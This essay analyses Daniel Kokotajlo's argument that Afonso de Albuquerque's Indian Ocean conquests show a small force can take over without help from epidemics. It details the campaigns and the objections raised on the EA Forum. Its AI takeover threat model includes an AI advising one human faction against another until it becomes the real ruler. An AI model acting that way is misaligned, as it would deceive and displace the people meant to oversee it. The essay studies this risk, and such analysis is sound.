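# Afonso de Albuquerque as a Precedent for Takeover by a Small Force: Kokotajlo's Case Without Epidemics

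## What did Kokotajlo use Albuquerque to show?

Afonso de Albuquerque (c. 1453–1515) was a Portuguese nobleman and soldier who governed Portugal's possessions in the Indian Ocean from 1509 until his death. With small forces he seized Goa on the west coast of India, Malacca on the strait that leads to the South China Sea, and Hormuz at the mouth of the Persian Gulf. Kokotajlo's blog post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, published on 29 February 2020, brought him into arguments about artificial intelligence.

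Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the post for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. It is about takeover, in which one actor gains control of a region or the world and the others cannot reverse it. In a comment soon afterwards, he said he was answering people he respected, including the AI researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, whom he had heard reason roughly as follows. To take over the world, an entity needs more power than the rest of the world combined. It must therefore start out very powerful, as the United States or China would, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. An AI project could grow that fast if AI began to improve AI in only one place, but such progress will more likely spread widely. In 2021 Kokotajlo named this reasoning "The China Argument" and called it a flawed model of how conquest works. Its first step is false if small forces have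 conquered much larger ones.

Two of Kokotajlo's three cases were Spanish. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. When he took the Aztec capital in 1521, he had some 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native allies. Francisco Pizarro entered Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He captured the Inca emperor at a meeting and then ruled through puppet emperors.

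Kokotajlo drew four lessons from these cases and from Albuquerque. A small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly even when it has a minuscule share of the world's resources, when its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its enemies', when it knows very little about the place at the start, and when its members are fighting each other. He concluded that a small AI taking over the world "in mildly favorable circumstances" is less implausible than people sometimes think, but added that a few historical cases prove nothing about AI.

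Albuquerque supports the four lessons unevenly, and he matters most for the one about technology. The Aztecs and Incas had never met horses, steel armour or gunpowder, so a sceptic can attribute the Spanish victories to a large technological advantage. Albuquerque's enemies had gunpowder, and by Kokotajlo's account they had more cannon than he did in several battles. The lesson about disunity also fits, since Albuquerque fought Portuguese turncoats, took Malacca against a rival's orders and lost his post to intrigue at home. The lesson about ignorance fits badly. Kokotajlo himself considered Albuquerque better placed than Cortés in this respect, and the Portuguese had spent a century building forts and taking ports along the African coast. On resources, Kokotajlo described the conquerors as, so to speak, non-state entities conquering states. That description fits Albuquerque poorly, because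 he was a royal governor carrying out a plan he had helped the king draw up. Kokotajlo did note that Albuquerque got more reinforcements from home than Cortés and Pizarro.

Kokotajlo explained all three cases by technology and "strategic and diplomatic cunning", and he attributed the cunning to experience. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. Applied to AI, this means a takeover might need no new physical technology. An AI might advise one human faction against another, help it win, and end up as the real ruler.

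### How he found his third case

Kokotajlo had not heard of Albuquerque on the morning he began writing. He wanted a third example besides Cortés and Pizarro, predicted from their cases that someone else had done something similar at about the same time, and went looking. He relied on Wikipedia for the history.

Kokotajlo offered the prediction as part of his answer to the charge of cherry-picking. It is some evidence for his explanation because, unlike an example picked from conquerors he already knew, it could have failed. But many different men could have fit the prediction, because he did not report fixing a region, ratio of forces or standard of success in advance. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely he was to find such a conqueror if his explanation were wrong. Suppose the chance was nine in ten if he was right, and six in ten if epidemics and luck explain Mexico and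 Peru. Finding Albuquerque then multiplies the odds on his explanation by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. These figures are invented, but six in ten is unlikely to be far too high, because Iberian crews were landing on so many of the world's coasts at the time.

He was also looking for a success, so a harder test would list the small European expeditions of the period and count the failures along with the victories. Kokotajlo expected that count to favour him because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a reader called Ramiro pointed to Africa and Brazil. Ramiro wrote that local peoples there sometimes played Europeans against each other, and that a quick takeover was impossible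 because there was no central government to seize. Another reader later brought up Japan and China, where the Portuguese achieved little.

Kokotajlo's 2020 post added Albuquerque to an older argument about the Spanish conquests. In a note on the post, he said the basic idea probably came from an earlier comment by a user named JoshuaFox, which he had forgotten. JoshuaFox had offered the Spanish in America as an example of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let its holder take over the world, and had argued that two such conquests could not be a fluke. A reply to that comment had already pointed out that the Spaniards were immune to the diseases they carried, unlike the people they fought.

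### The disease objection

Within days, two users on the Effective Altruism Forum raised disease again, lucy.ea8 on 2 March and adamShimi on 3 March. Kokotajlo replied in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that disease was probably part of the explanation for Cortés and Pizarro, "but not Afonso". In the copy of the text that lacks his later edits, he had already written that plague and civil war played no part in Albuquerque's success. lucy.ea8 was unimpressed and answered that history has always had wars and victors, and that Albuquerque was one more victor.

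Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI forecasting, made the case at greater length. Citing Charles Mann, Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond, he took historians to agree that Old World diseases were the main reason the American empires fell. In Peru, an epidemic had killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, setting off the civil war that Pizarro encountered. Barnett compared this with Africa, where many societies had technology no better than the Aztecs' but people had immunity to Old World diseases. Europeans could not conquer those societies until the late nineteenth century. If disease explained the American conquests, he argued, people who worry about AI should study engineered pandemics rather than small strategic advantages.

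Europeans' failure to conquer Africa is weaker evidence against Kokotajlo's argument than it seems. As he pointed out, if tropical disease kept them out, their failure doesn't show that technology and cunning would not have been enough.

Kokotajlo made two replies to the main objection, that disease made the European conquests in the Americas possible. First, Albuquerque won without any help from disease. Second, Kokotajlo claimed that disease cannot have cut the Native Americans' strength by more than about 90%. If the original lesson is that a force with a small advantage can take over a region 10,000 times its size, that cut still leaves the region 1,000 times stronger than the invaders. The lesson would then hold only in chaotic times, but Kokotajlo thought these were common, since civil wars and ordinary wars break out often enough without an epidemic.

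Barnett argued that a society that loses 90% of its people loses more than 90% of its power, because its chain of command is gone and it has more or less stopped existing. Another commenter summarized his view as a loss of 99.9% or more of its power, and Barnett and Kokotajlo both accepted that as fair. Applying Kokotajlo's calculation to a 99.9% loss leaves the defenders only ten times as strong as the attackers, and native allies could close that gap. The second reply therefore depends on how an epidemic affects a government's ability to coordinate. Barnett thought epidemics do special damage because an outside enemy tends to unite people, while a plague they do not understand sets them against each other. Kokotajlo answered that the deaths at the time were nearer 50% and that Cortés had won his most important allies before smallpox arrived. He also expected that the Black Death had not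 led to bands of adventurers taking over European kingdoms, but admitted that he had not looked into it.

### What the Albuquerque reply has to establish

The reply about Albuquerque avoids the quarrel over percentages, which is its attraction. Written out, it needs more than the absence of plague:

1. Albuquerque took over a region whose defenders were far stronger than his own force.
2. Epidemics did not weaken those defenders.
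3. Nothing else so unusual did an epidemic's work for him, such as heavy backing from a state or rulers who did not care enough to fight.
4. Therefore a small force with modest advantages can take over a region without an epidemic.
5. Cortés and Pizarro had advantages at least as great as Albuquerque's, and their task was no harder.
6. Therefore they too could have won without epidemics.

Line 4 is the claim that takeover by a small force does not always need disease. Line 6 is the claim that disease was not necessary in Mexico and Peru. Kokotajlo conflated the two in his answer to Barnett when he inferred from Albuquerque's success that disease in the Americas was a contributing factor rather than the primary explanation. That inference depends on line 5, which is doubtful. Although the Spaniards had the larger lead in weapons, they set out to bring down whole empires, while Albuquerque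 wanted strategic ports. Barnett objected to the precedent on this ground.

Line 4 would be enough for the argument about AI. The China Argument holds that an entity must outmatch everyone else combined, and a single sound counterexample from history would count against the model of conquest behind it. Barnett granted that small groups with little advantage can take over large areas. He denied that small advantages are often sufficient by themselves, and one case is almost no evidence of how often they are.

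Retreating to line 4 also weakens Kokotajlo's argument against luck and genius. He had ruled them out because three such conquerors came from one corner of the world within a few years of each other. If disease explains two of the three conquests, only Albuquerque's is left to explain. Kokotajlo acknowledged this to Barnett, saying that one could then call Albuquerque lucky or a genius "without stretching credibility". He did not want to accept that conclusion, because he still gave technology and cunning most of the credit in Mexico and Peru. So his first reply to the disease objection is open to the luck explanation unless his second reply also holds.

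### How his confidence changed

At first Kokotajlo partly conceded. Within days he had credited lucy.ea8 and Barnett in the post and added a caveat to its four lessons: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." But after reading Mann's *1493* in April 2020, on lucy.ea8's recommendation, he thought that Mann exaggerated the role of smallpox, because it reached Mexico only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the city, and it also struck Cortés's native allies.

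Before reading William Prescott's nineteenth-century histories of the two Spanish conquests, Kokotajlo wrote down what he expected to find, with confidence levels, in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. He scored himself afterwards. He had been 80% confident that he would give Cortés more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox. He marked that prediction correct, commenting that the chance was "definitely" above 10% and possibly above 50%. This only partly answers Barnett, because it leaves open that Cortés would more likely than not have lost without smallpox. Every prediction concerned Cortés or Pizarro, so the strictest test Kokotajlo set himself did not cover Albuquerque.

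Kokotajlo later withdrew the caveat, writing that after reading "three giant history books" he could say his original claims had been correct. Reviewing the post in 2021, he judged that it had held up very well and that the disease criticism seemed "pretty wrong". When he gathered his posts on the subject into a sequence, *Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future*, he recommended this one as the third to read for anyone with time for only three. His note in the post does not name the three history books, and a reader asked for their titles. Readers can check his change of mind against Prescott for Mexico and Peru, but for the Indian Ocean they have only his word that the books supported his claims.

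Kokotajlo published his best-known takeover scenario, *AI 2027*, with colleagues in April 2025. It hardly needs Albuquerque's precedent of a small, outnumbered force, because its AIs are already numerous and well supplied before any takeover begins. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, told Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that the story opens with coding agents that gradually take over AI research. Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours a world in which a few companies each run a million copies of their smartest AIs.

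## How did Albuquerque take Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, and where did he fail?

Albuquerque captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, never with more than about 1,700 Portuguese soldiers, but he lost two of the three after first taking them and had to come back. He never took Calicut or Aden. The campaigns took longer and went worse than in Kokotajlo's three-bullet summary, where Albuquerque helps the king draw up a plan in 1506 to seize the Indian Ocean's strategic ports and shut everyone else out of its trade, and completes it by 1513.

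### The royal plan and the battle of Diu

Vasco da Gama reached India by sea in 1498. In 1505 King Manuel I sent a viceroy, Francisco de Almeida, to build forts and keep a fleet there, and by then the king also wanted to reach Malacca before the Castilians. The plan was therefore royal policy at least a year before the date in Kokotajlo's post. Albuquerque may well have contributed to it, since he had gone to India in 1503 and was back in Portugal before he sailed again in 1506. The king's orders to him named Hormuz, Aden and Malacca, but not Goa, which became his most famous conquest.

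Almeida also fought the naval battle that cleared the way for the later conquests. On 3 February 1509 he attacked an Egyptian fleet and its Indian allies in the harbour of Diu, in the sultanate of Gujarat, to avenge his son, who had died fighting them the year before. He had 18 sailing ships and 1,300 men at arms, according to a letter of the time in *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman*, a collection of translated documents, though another account in the collection says about 1,200 men. The military history site Weapons and Warfare estimates that the other side had six Egyptian carracks (large sailing ships), six galleys, four Gujarati carracks and perhaps a hundred small craft, with four to five thousand men. Almeida's men captured four ships and two galleys and sank or burned the rest. According to a report to King Manuel, the sultan of Egypt later heard that Malik Ayaz, the governor of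 Diu and supposedly his ally, had sold the fleet to the Portuguese.

In his June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that Albuquerque's conquests involved "defeating the Ottoman Empire in several naval battles". He most likely meant the battle of Diu, but Albuquerque did not fight there. He was in India, waiting for Almeida to hand over the governorship. The defeated fleet belonged to the Mamluk sultanate of Egypt, which was a separate state from the Ottoman Empire. After the defeat, the Mamluk ruler wrote to ask the Ottoman sultan for a good naval commander, and the sultan answered that he had sent the man elsewhere, according to *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman*. The Ottomans did not conquer Egypt until 1517, more than a year after Albuquerque died.

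### The first hold on Hormuz

Albuquerque began his own campaigns before he became a governor. In 1507 he split off from a larger fleet with six ships and about 500 men, and by the summer he could not feed them. In a letter that *Portuguese conquest of Hormuz* reproduces, he wrote that 120 men were sick and that he had turned towards Hormuz for food, because he and his men would rather "die like knights" than starve slowly. On the way he attacked towns on the Omani coast, including Muscat.

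Hormuz was a rich island city, and Khwaja Ata, a Bengali eunuch, governed it in the king's name. When the Portuguese arrived at the end of September, Khwaja Ata surrounded them with light boats and armed merchantmen. According to the Portuguese account in *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman*, Albuquerque fired first, when he saw the enemy's gun-ports open. One of his ships sank a large vessel from Cambay with a volley, and the defenders fled in such disorder that many were killed by their own side's arrows. Albuquerque then burned the ships along the beach and bombarded the suburbs until the king asked for peace. That part of the story comes from Birch's translation of the *Commentaries of Afonso Dalboquerque* (2010), a reissue of the biography that Albuquerque's son published about forty years after his father's death.

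According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, Hormuz recognized King Manuel as its sovereign in the treaty of 10 October 1507, promised him 15,000 gold ashrafis a year and contributed to building a Portuguese fort beside the palace. The arrangement lasted about four months. Some of Albuquerque's men deserted to Khwaja Ata, who refused to return them and set them to casting cannon. Albuquerque wanted to land and fight over the deserters, but his captains refused to go with him and advised him to come back in a year with more ships and men. *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman* preserves their signed refusal, dated 5 January 1508. By early February four of the captains had sailed away. Almeida took their side and began his own correspondence with the ruler of Hormuz.

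Before leaving, Albuquerque threatened to complete the fort with the bones of the city's princes if he returned to find it unfinished, saying that the king of Portugal "had never won anything that he later lost". When he returned in September 1508, Khwaja Ata had Almeida's support, and Albuquerque left again without taking the city.

### Calicut, and Goa twice

Albuquerque took over from Almeida as governor late in 1509, and his first large operation, in January 1510, was a disaster. He and Fernando Coutinho, the marshal of Portugal, who had just arrived with a fleet, attacked Calicut, the great pepper port of south-west India. They had 22 ships, four galleys and 2,000 men, according to a letter in *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman*. The two commanders had sworn to wait for each other, but Albuquerque landed first and began to plunder. Coutinho, annoyed, set fire to the city and marched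 half a league inland to burn the king's palace.

The letter-writer had heard that about 20,000 men then counterattacked. They caught the Portuguese in a narrow road where muskets were useless and threw missiles down from barricades on both sides. Coutinho died with 68 others. The letter-writer credited Albuquerque with saving the rest. In another version, Albuquerque tried to turn back for Coutinho but could not get through the crowd, and his men carried him unconscious to the shore after a dart hit him in the throat and a stone hit him on the head.

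A few weeks later he set out for the Red Sea with 22 ships but, as he told the king, changed course for Goa, which belonged to the sultanate of Bijapur. Timoji, a Hindu sea captain, joined him. The first capture was almost bloodless. According to *The Portuguese Commander Albuquerque’s Entrance into Goa and Description of Malabar*, an extract from the *Commentaries*, about 1,000 Portuguese and 200 men from the Malabar coast walked in behind a friar with a cross, and the leading Muslims handed over the keys. Albuquerque's men found 40 large field guns, 55 howitzers, 160 horses and a great store of powder inside, and 40 ships and 16 light galleys at the shore. This supports Kokotajlo's point that Albuquerque's enemies had plenty of artillery.

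A modern tally of the same expedition is much larger: 1,600 Portuguese, 220 men from Malabar, 2,000 of Timoji's men and 3,000 slaves who fought. If it is right, the Portuguese made up less than a quarter of the force. Bijapur's army, over 40,000 strong by the same tally, returned in May, and Albuquerque abandoned Goa on 30 May, having lost about 200 Portuguese. The monsoon then kept his ships in the river until August, under fire and short of food.

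More ships arrived from Portugal that autumn, and in November he tried again. Far Outliers' *Goa Falls to Portugal, 1510* (2025), a blog's extract from Roger Crowley's popular history, puts his force at 19 ships and 1,600 men. Timoji raised another 4,000 men and 60 small vessels, and the ruler of Honavar, down the coast, sent a "reputed" 15,000 by land. The garrison of 8,000 included experienced Turkish and Persian mercenaries, and it had Venetian and Genoese renegades who could cast cannon. Another count gives 34 ships and 1,680 Portuguese against 8,000 to 10,000 defenders with 200 guns. On 25 November Albuquerque decided not to wait any longer. He split his men into three groups, attacked from two directions and took the city.

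About 50 Portuguese died and 300 were wounded, together one in five of those who landed. The usual figure for the other side, more than 6,800 dead, does not show how many died in the fighting, because the Portuguese went on killing Muslim townspeople after they had won.

While Albuquerque was away at Malacca in 1511, Bijapur's troops crossed back onto the island of Goa. He later estimated that the Portuguese forts in India had held a thousand men in total, nearly 700 of them in Goa. Bijapur held a fort at Banastarim, on the edge of the island, until November 1512, when Albuquerque besieged it with 4,000 men and its commander surrendered. Securing Goa had taken him two years and nine months from when he first entered it.

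### Malacca

When Diogo Lopes de Sequeira visited Malacca in 1509, its sultan killed some of his men and seized others, along with some of his goods, according to an early Portuguese description in *A Momentous Journey*. Albuquerque came in 1511 to retaliate, with about 16 ships, 1,500 Portuguese and 800 Indian and Chinese auxiliaries. The figures usually given for the defence are 20,000 men, 20 elephants and 8,000 firearms and cannon, though the last is believable only if it includes every handgun in the city.

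A river divided Malacca, and the battle depended on control of the bridge across it, which the defenders had fortified with guns, ditches and a wooden tower. Chapter XXII of the *Commentaries* (Birch) dates Albuquerque's first attack to St James's Day, 25 July. Two columns landed to meet at the bridge. When the sultan charged one of them from behind on an elephant, the Portuguese opened their ranks and stabbed at the elephants with lances until they took fright. But the Portuguese could not stay, and after they returned to their ships, the sultan rebuilt his stockades and strengthened the bridge.

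A second assault in August succeeded. This time Albuquerque left men posted at the streets leading to the bridge, and once the city was clearly lost, its leading merchants surrendered to him. Sultan Mahmud escaped inland. The count of 28 Portuguese dead is surprisingly low for two assaults on a fortified bridge, and no count of the Malay dead exists.

### Aden, and Hormuz again

Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, was next on the king's list. Albuquerque arrived in March 1513 with about 20 ships. Estimates of his Portuguese force in histories range from 1,000 to 1,700, and he also had several hundred men from Malabar. An eyewitness, apparently the Francisco de Albuquerque who wrote to King Manuel that October, described the initial talks. Afonso de Albuquerque claimed to have come to defend the city against the Turks, and told its governor to open the gates and receive the Portuguese flag.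 The governor replied that he was his king's slave and could receive no other flag. He offered to meet Albuquerque with thirty men on each side, but Albuquerque answered that he would bring all his men.

Albuquerque attacked Aden the next morning, the day before Easter. The defenders fled from the first stretch of wall that the Portuguese climbed, but elsewhere the rotten ladders collapsed under the men's weight. The retreat was worse than the assault, because the troops panicked and ran for the boats although the gates were shut and no enemy was outside the walls. The eyewitness clung to the side of a boat for an hour before its captain let him in. He told the king that Aden's only strength was its walls, and that the Portuguese had come without sound ladders, rams or picks. Albuquerque sailed on into the Red Sea, achieved little there and passed Aden again on the way home without taking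 it.

Albuquerque therefore did not complete the plan in 1513. At the end of that year he held only one of the three places in his orders, Malacca. He never took Aden, and he took Hormuz in 1515, when he returned with 27 ships, about 1,500 Portuguese and 700 men from Malabar. He met almost no resistance. A Persian minister, Rais Ahmad, controlled the young king, and Albuquerque's men stabbed the minister to death at a meeting. The king then let the Portuguese garrison the fort they had begun eight years earlier. Albuquerque died at sea off Goa that December.

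Kokotajlo also listed the Mughals among the powers that Portugal had gained a lead over, but Babur founded the Mughal state in 1526, after Albuquerque's death. This error and the one about the Ottomans make Albuquerque's opponents look larger than they were. The states he fought were Hormuz, Calicut, Bijapur, Malacca and Aden.

### How far to trust the numbers

Nearly all of these figures, including those in modern tallies, come from Portuguese writers, most of whom had reasons to exaggerate. King Manuel announced the victories to Pope Leo X in a 1513 letter that Soares (2004), in *A Carta de D. Manuel ao Papa Leão X (1513)*, says has "an almost journalistic sensationalism". A June 1513 report, summarized in British History Online's *East Indies*, gave the Hindu king of Vijayanagara 1,500 war elephants, 40,000 horsemen and as much infantry as he wished. Albuquerque could be selective too.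 When he recalled the month of the rout at Calicut, January 1510, for the king, he mentioned leaving the enemy's ships in flames.

Albuquerque's Portuguese critics may have overstated his losses. In a complaint to the king, they charged him with losing some 500 men at Calicut and, apparently, Goa. The figures given above for Calicut and the first occupation of Goa total about 270.

Portuguese counts of their own soldiers are more reliable than their counts of the enemy, because officers had to feed and pay their own men but could only guess at enemy numbers. At Malacca, 20,000 defenders against 2,300 attackers is nearly nine to one. Even if the Portuguese doubled the true number of defenders, Albuquerque was outnumbered by a little over four to one. The odds at Goa in November 1510 are less clear. The 8,000 defenders outnumbered the 1,600 Portuguese five to one, but with the men that Timoji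 and Honavar are supposed to have sent, the attackers would have outnumbered the garrison by more than two to one. Most of those allies probably took no part in the storming, since Albuquerque chose not to wait, but the garrison still had to take them into account.

So he generally beat forces a few times the size of his own. The 10,000-to-one ratio in Kokotajlo's reply to Barnett compares an invader with a whole region, and none of these battles had odds close to that.

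### Counting the failures

In the post, Kokotajlo denied that the conquerors had failed many times and succeeded only a few. When someone at the 2020 talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve parties that had wandered around the Americas and starved. He guessed that some attempts on India had probably failed too, but did not mention that several of the failures were Albuquerque's.

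| Date | Target | Attackers | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept.–Oct. 1507 | Hormuz | 6 ships, about 500 men | Larger fleet, no reliable count | Submitted; lost by February 1508 |
| Sept. 1508 | Hormuz | A few ships | Khwaja Ata, with Almeida's support | Failure |
| Jan. 1510 | Calicut | 26 vessels, 2,000 men | About 20,000 | Failure, at least 69 dead |
| Feb. 1510 | Goa | 1,000–1,600 Portuguese, plus auxiliaries | Almost none at first, then over 40,000 | Taken; lost in May |
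| Nov. 1510 | Goa | 1,600–1,680 Portuguese, plus allies | 8,000–10,000 | Lasting success |
| July–Aug. 1511 | Malacca | 1,500 Portuguese, 800 auxiliaries | 20,000 | Lasting success at the second assault |
| Mar. 1513 | Aden | 1,000–1,700 Portuguese, plus auxiliaries | Garrison of unknown size | Failure |
| 1515 | Hormuz | 1,500 Portuguese, 700 auxiliaries | Little resistance | Lasting success |

Three of the eight attempts brought a lasting gain. Counted by city, he succeeded at three out of five, because he went back to Hormuz and Goa until he held them. The table leaves out his raids on smaller towns, which mostly succeeded, and the fortunes of other Portuguese commanders. Almeida, the victor of Diu, landed near the Cape of Good Hope with 200 men on his way home in March 1510 and stole some cattle. About 120 local herders, fighting mainly with stones and other missiles, killed him, eight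 other captains or noblemen and about 50 more, according to *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman*.

Kokotajlo's claim is therefore wrong about Albuquerque, but this only partly weakens his wider argument, because a force that survives its defeats does not need to win every time. Albuquerque had much more to fall back on than Cortés or Pizarro, and could usually get back to his ships and try again with fresh men from Portugal.

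The failures give more reason to reconsider luck as an explanation. Albuquerque nearly died at Calicut within months of taking office, before he had captured either Goa or Malacca. His critics thought he had been lucky all along. They told the king that no one except Albuquerque would have escaped at Hormuz, Calicut and Goa if the Muslims had wished otherwise. These critics were enemies who wanted him gone, but the other accounts agree with them about how narrow the escape was, at least at Calicut.

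## If epidemics did not help the Portuguese, what did?

Albuquerque won with the help of local allies, distracted enemies, ships with heavy guns, and reinforcements from Portugal every year. Kokotajlo wrote that "Plague and civil war were not involved in Afonso's success". He was very nearly right about plague. He was right about civil war only if the term excludes child rulers, palace killings and merchants with a grudge against their sultan, all of which Albuquerque benefited from.

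### Disease

The damage an infection does depends on how many people have already had it. If smallpox circulates constantly, most people catch it in childhood and the surviving adults are immune, but in a population that has never had it, soldiers, farmers and rulers can all fall ill within weeks of each other. The peoples of the Indian Ocean had traded with the Mediterranean since Roman times, so they already had most of the diseases the Portuguese carried. Reid and Jiang (2006), in *The Battle of the Microbes*, place Southeast Asia within the "Disease Pools of Eurasia", though they warn that long-term data for the humid tropics are sparse. The worst collapses after contact with Europeans came in the Americas and in remote places such as the Pacific islands, where populations fell by as much as 80 to 95 per cent within 100 to 150 years, according to Newson (2006) in *The Pathology of Discovery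 and Conquest*.

The Portuguese did bring India one new infection. Bhavamisra, a sixteenth-century doctor in Varanasi, identified a new form of syphilis and called it "the Frank disease", after the local word for Europeans (Pearson 2011, *Medical Connections*). But syphilis spreads slowly and usually takes years to kill, so it could not have weakened a city in time for a siege.

An epidemic did help the Portuguese once, before Albuquerque was governor. In 1504 the ruler of Calicut attacked Cochin, where the Portuguese had just built a fort. *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (de Jesus, 2021) gives a sober estimate of at most about 5,000 attackers against 130 Portuguese and Cochin's small army, where chroniclers wrote of 80,000 against a hundred Portuguese. Calicut lost hundreds of men in the fighting and many more afterwards in an epidemic. De Jesus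 credits the defence mostly to the lagoon around Cochin, which forced the attackers through narrow crossings under fire, so the epidemic was at most a secondary cause. Still, Cochin became the main Portuguese base in India, and Albuquerque inherited it.

Sickness constantly weakened Albuquerque's own force. Nearly a quarter of his men were ill when he turned towards Hormuz in 1507, and fevers spread through the force that built the fort at Malacca. Roger Crowley's history *Conquerors* describes the high mortality at sea in detail, according to Publishers Weekly's review. Jared Diamond writes in Discover's *The Arrow of Disease* that disease decimated would-be European conquerors in tropical Asia as well as in Africa. Disease therefore probably worked against Albuquerque. That makes him a better answer to the disease objection than Kokotajlo claimed, since he won with sick men against mostly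 healthy ones.

### Who helped him, and why

Albuquerque went to Goa, which Bijapur ruled, in 1510 largely because Timoji, his Hindu ally, told him it was weakly defended. Yusuf Adil Shah, the founder of Bijapur's ruling dynasty, died at about this time (historians disagree about the month) and left the throne to a boy, Ismail. Many of Goa's Hindus resented Bijapur's taxes. Timoji had his own reasons for helping, and after the first capture Albuquerque put him in charge of collecting the land taxes.

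Bijapur's other troubles mattered even more in November. Its army had been over 40,000 strong when it drove the Portuguese out in May, but by the second attack the main force had gone inland, leaving a garrison of 8,000 to 10,000. If those figures are roughly right, troubles elsewhere had drawn away at least three-quarters of the men Albuquerque would otherwise have faced. That is not much less than the reduction in the Native Americans' strength that Kokotajlo thought disease could have caused, which he put at about 90% at most. But Bijapur's soldiers were still alive and could come back, as they did in 1511.

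Malacca was divided in another way. Sultan Mahmud had executed his chief minister and much of the minister's family in 1510, and foreign merchants ran most of the city's trade. The sultan was holding some Chinese junks in port for a war of his own, and their captains lent Albuquerque boats for the landing. Nina Chatu, a Hindu merchant from south India, had looked after the Portuguese prisoners taken in 1509, and Albuquerque rewarded him with authority over the city's Hindus. None of these people could have taken Malacca for Albuquerque, but they did not feel bound to die defending it.

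At Hormuz in 1515, a quarrel inside the palace gave the Portuguese an opportunity. Rais Ahmad had pushed aside an older kinsman, the vizier Nur al-Din, and held the young king more or less captive. Both the king and Nur al-Din gained when Albuquerque's men killed Rais Ahmad, which largely explains why the city hardly resisted.

Kokotajlo asked in the post why no local ruler ever exploited the conquerors' divisions and won. Khwaja Ata did so at Hormuz in 1507 and 1508, when he used both Albuquerque's deserters and Albuquerque's superior, Almeida, to his own advantage. Albuquerque did not regain the city while Khwaja Ata was alive.

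Albuquerque did badly where he found no one inside the city to work with. The governor of Aden stayed loyal to his king and shut the gates. No faction in Calicut supported the assault of 1510, which ended in a rout. Albuquerque later got a fort there by treaty, after the ruler died and his heir made peace. He wrote to King Manuel that he was sure the heir had poisoned the old ruler, because he had urged the heir to do so in all his letters. Five cities are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern fits Kokotajlo's remark that local allies were "crucial" to Albuquerque's success.

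So the case involves disorder, though no helpful epidemics. Kokotajlo first limited his lessons to "times of chaos & disruption" and then withdrew the limit, which Albuquerque's case does little to justify. But a boy on the throne, an overly powerful minister and a neighbour at war are ordinary circumstances. If that much disorder is enough, the limit excludes very little. Kokotajlo had made roughly this point to Barnett when he said that chaotic times are common.

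### Ships and guns

In ACOUP's *Collections* (2021), the military historian Bret Devereaux gives the strongest statement of the technological explanation. He calls Portuguese warships "functionally unbeatable by anything else afloat in the region" and attributes this to differences in shipbuilding. Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, quoted the passage when discussing Kokotajlo's argument. De Jesus gives some of the details. The Portuguese built ships that could withstand firing heavy guns, and sources from the start of the century describe them sailing in line and firing from the side. Some Asian ships had no iron nails in their hulls and broke up more easily under fire. Apart from China and a few others, Asian states had no war fleets, so the Portuguese were often fighting merchants.

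If Devereaux is right, the case fits Kokotajlo's lesson about technology less well than it seems to. Kokotajlo thought Portuguese ships, armour and cannon were better, but "not dramatically". An unbeatable fleet is a dramatic advantage, even if the soldiers it lands are only slightly better armed than the defenders.

But "unbeatable" is too strong. In *Giving the Devil His Diu*, Winter objects to the common claim that the battle of Diu proves no Indian Ocean state could challenge the Portuguese at sea again. Malik Ayaz, the governor of Diu, survived the battle and kept up a private war against them until shortly before his death in 1522. That same year, a Chinese fleet of sturdy junks soundly defeated a Portuguese squadron. The Portuguese lead in guns was also shrinking. By 1546, according to de Jesus, a Portuguese official had identified more than 130 cannon bearing the royal arms in the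 kingdoms around Cochin, where smugglers had sold them.

Kokotajlo argued that ships cannot be the whole explanation, because Albuquerque also fought many battles on land. The siege of Banastarim, on the edge of Goa, supports his argument. Albuquerque expected to batter the fort from his ships, but de Jesus reports that the guns had little effect. This fits the historian Tonio Andrade's argument, summarized by ACOUP, that thick Indian and Chinese walls, often filled with rammed earth, absorbed early cannon fire far better than European castle walls did. The Portuguese won at Banastarim with infantry. On the advice of veterans of the wars in Italy, Albuquerque had drilled companies of men with pikes and arquebuses (early handguns) to move in set formations, and their advance drove the enemy back into the fort. The Portuguese also wore iron plate, while many soldiers in south India fought in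 cotton jackets.

But these land battles took place within reach of the water. In 1547 a later governor, João de Castro, landed about 1,800 men in Gujarat and faced the sultan, who had around 5,000. The Gujaratis retreated to draw him away from his boats. Castro saw the trap and went back to the shore, where the sultan declined to fight him. Both commanders evidently thought that the Portuguese advantage did not extend far inland. Albuquerque's targets were all ports, so he rarely had to fight far from the water.

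### Did the sails matter?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different naval advantage in a comment on the post. Winds in the Indian Ocean blow from the south-west for half the year and from the north-east for the rest, and local merchants planned their voyages around them. The Portuguese had the lateen, a triangular sail set on a long slanting yard. Wentworth argued that it let them tack, or zigzag into the wind, so they could go where they liked while local fleets waited for the wind to change. The Portuguese were also willing to cross open ocean. One ship carries as much as thousands of pack horses, so whoever controlled the water could feed their own garrisons and cut off food to the enemy's.

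This made Kokotajlo more confident that technology had been necessary, but he was puzzled that nobody had copied the lateen sail sooner if it was so useful. He had read on Wikipedia that it had been in the Mediterranean for centuries and reached the Indian Ocean only with the Portuguese, after which local sailors adopted it within twenty years. Yet Egypt's rulers had kept fleets in both seas.

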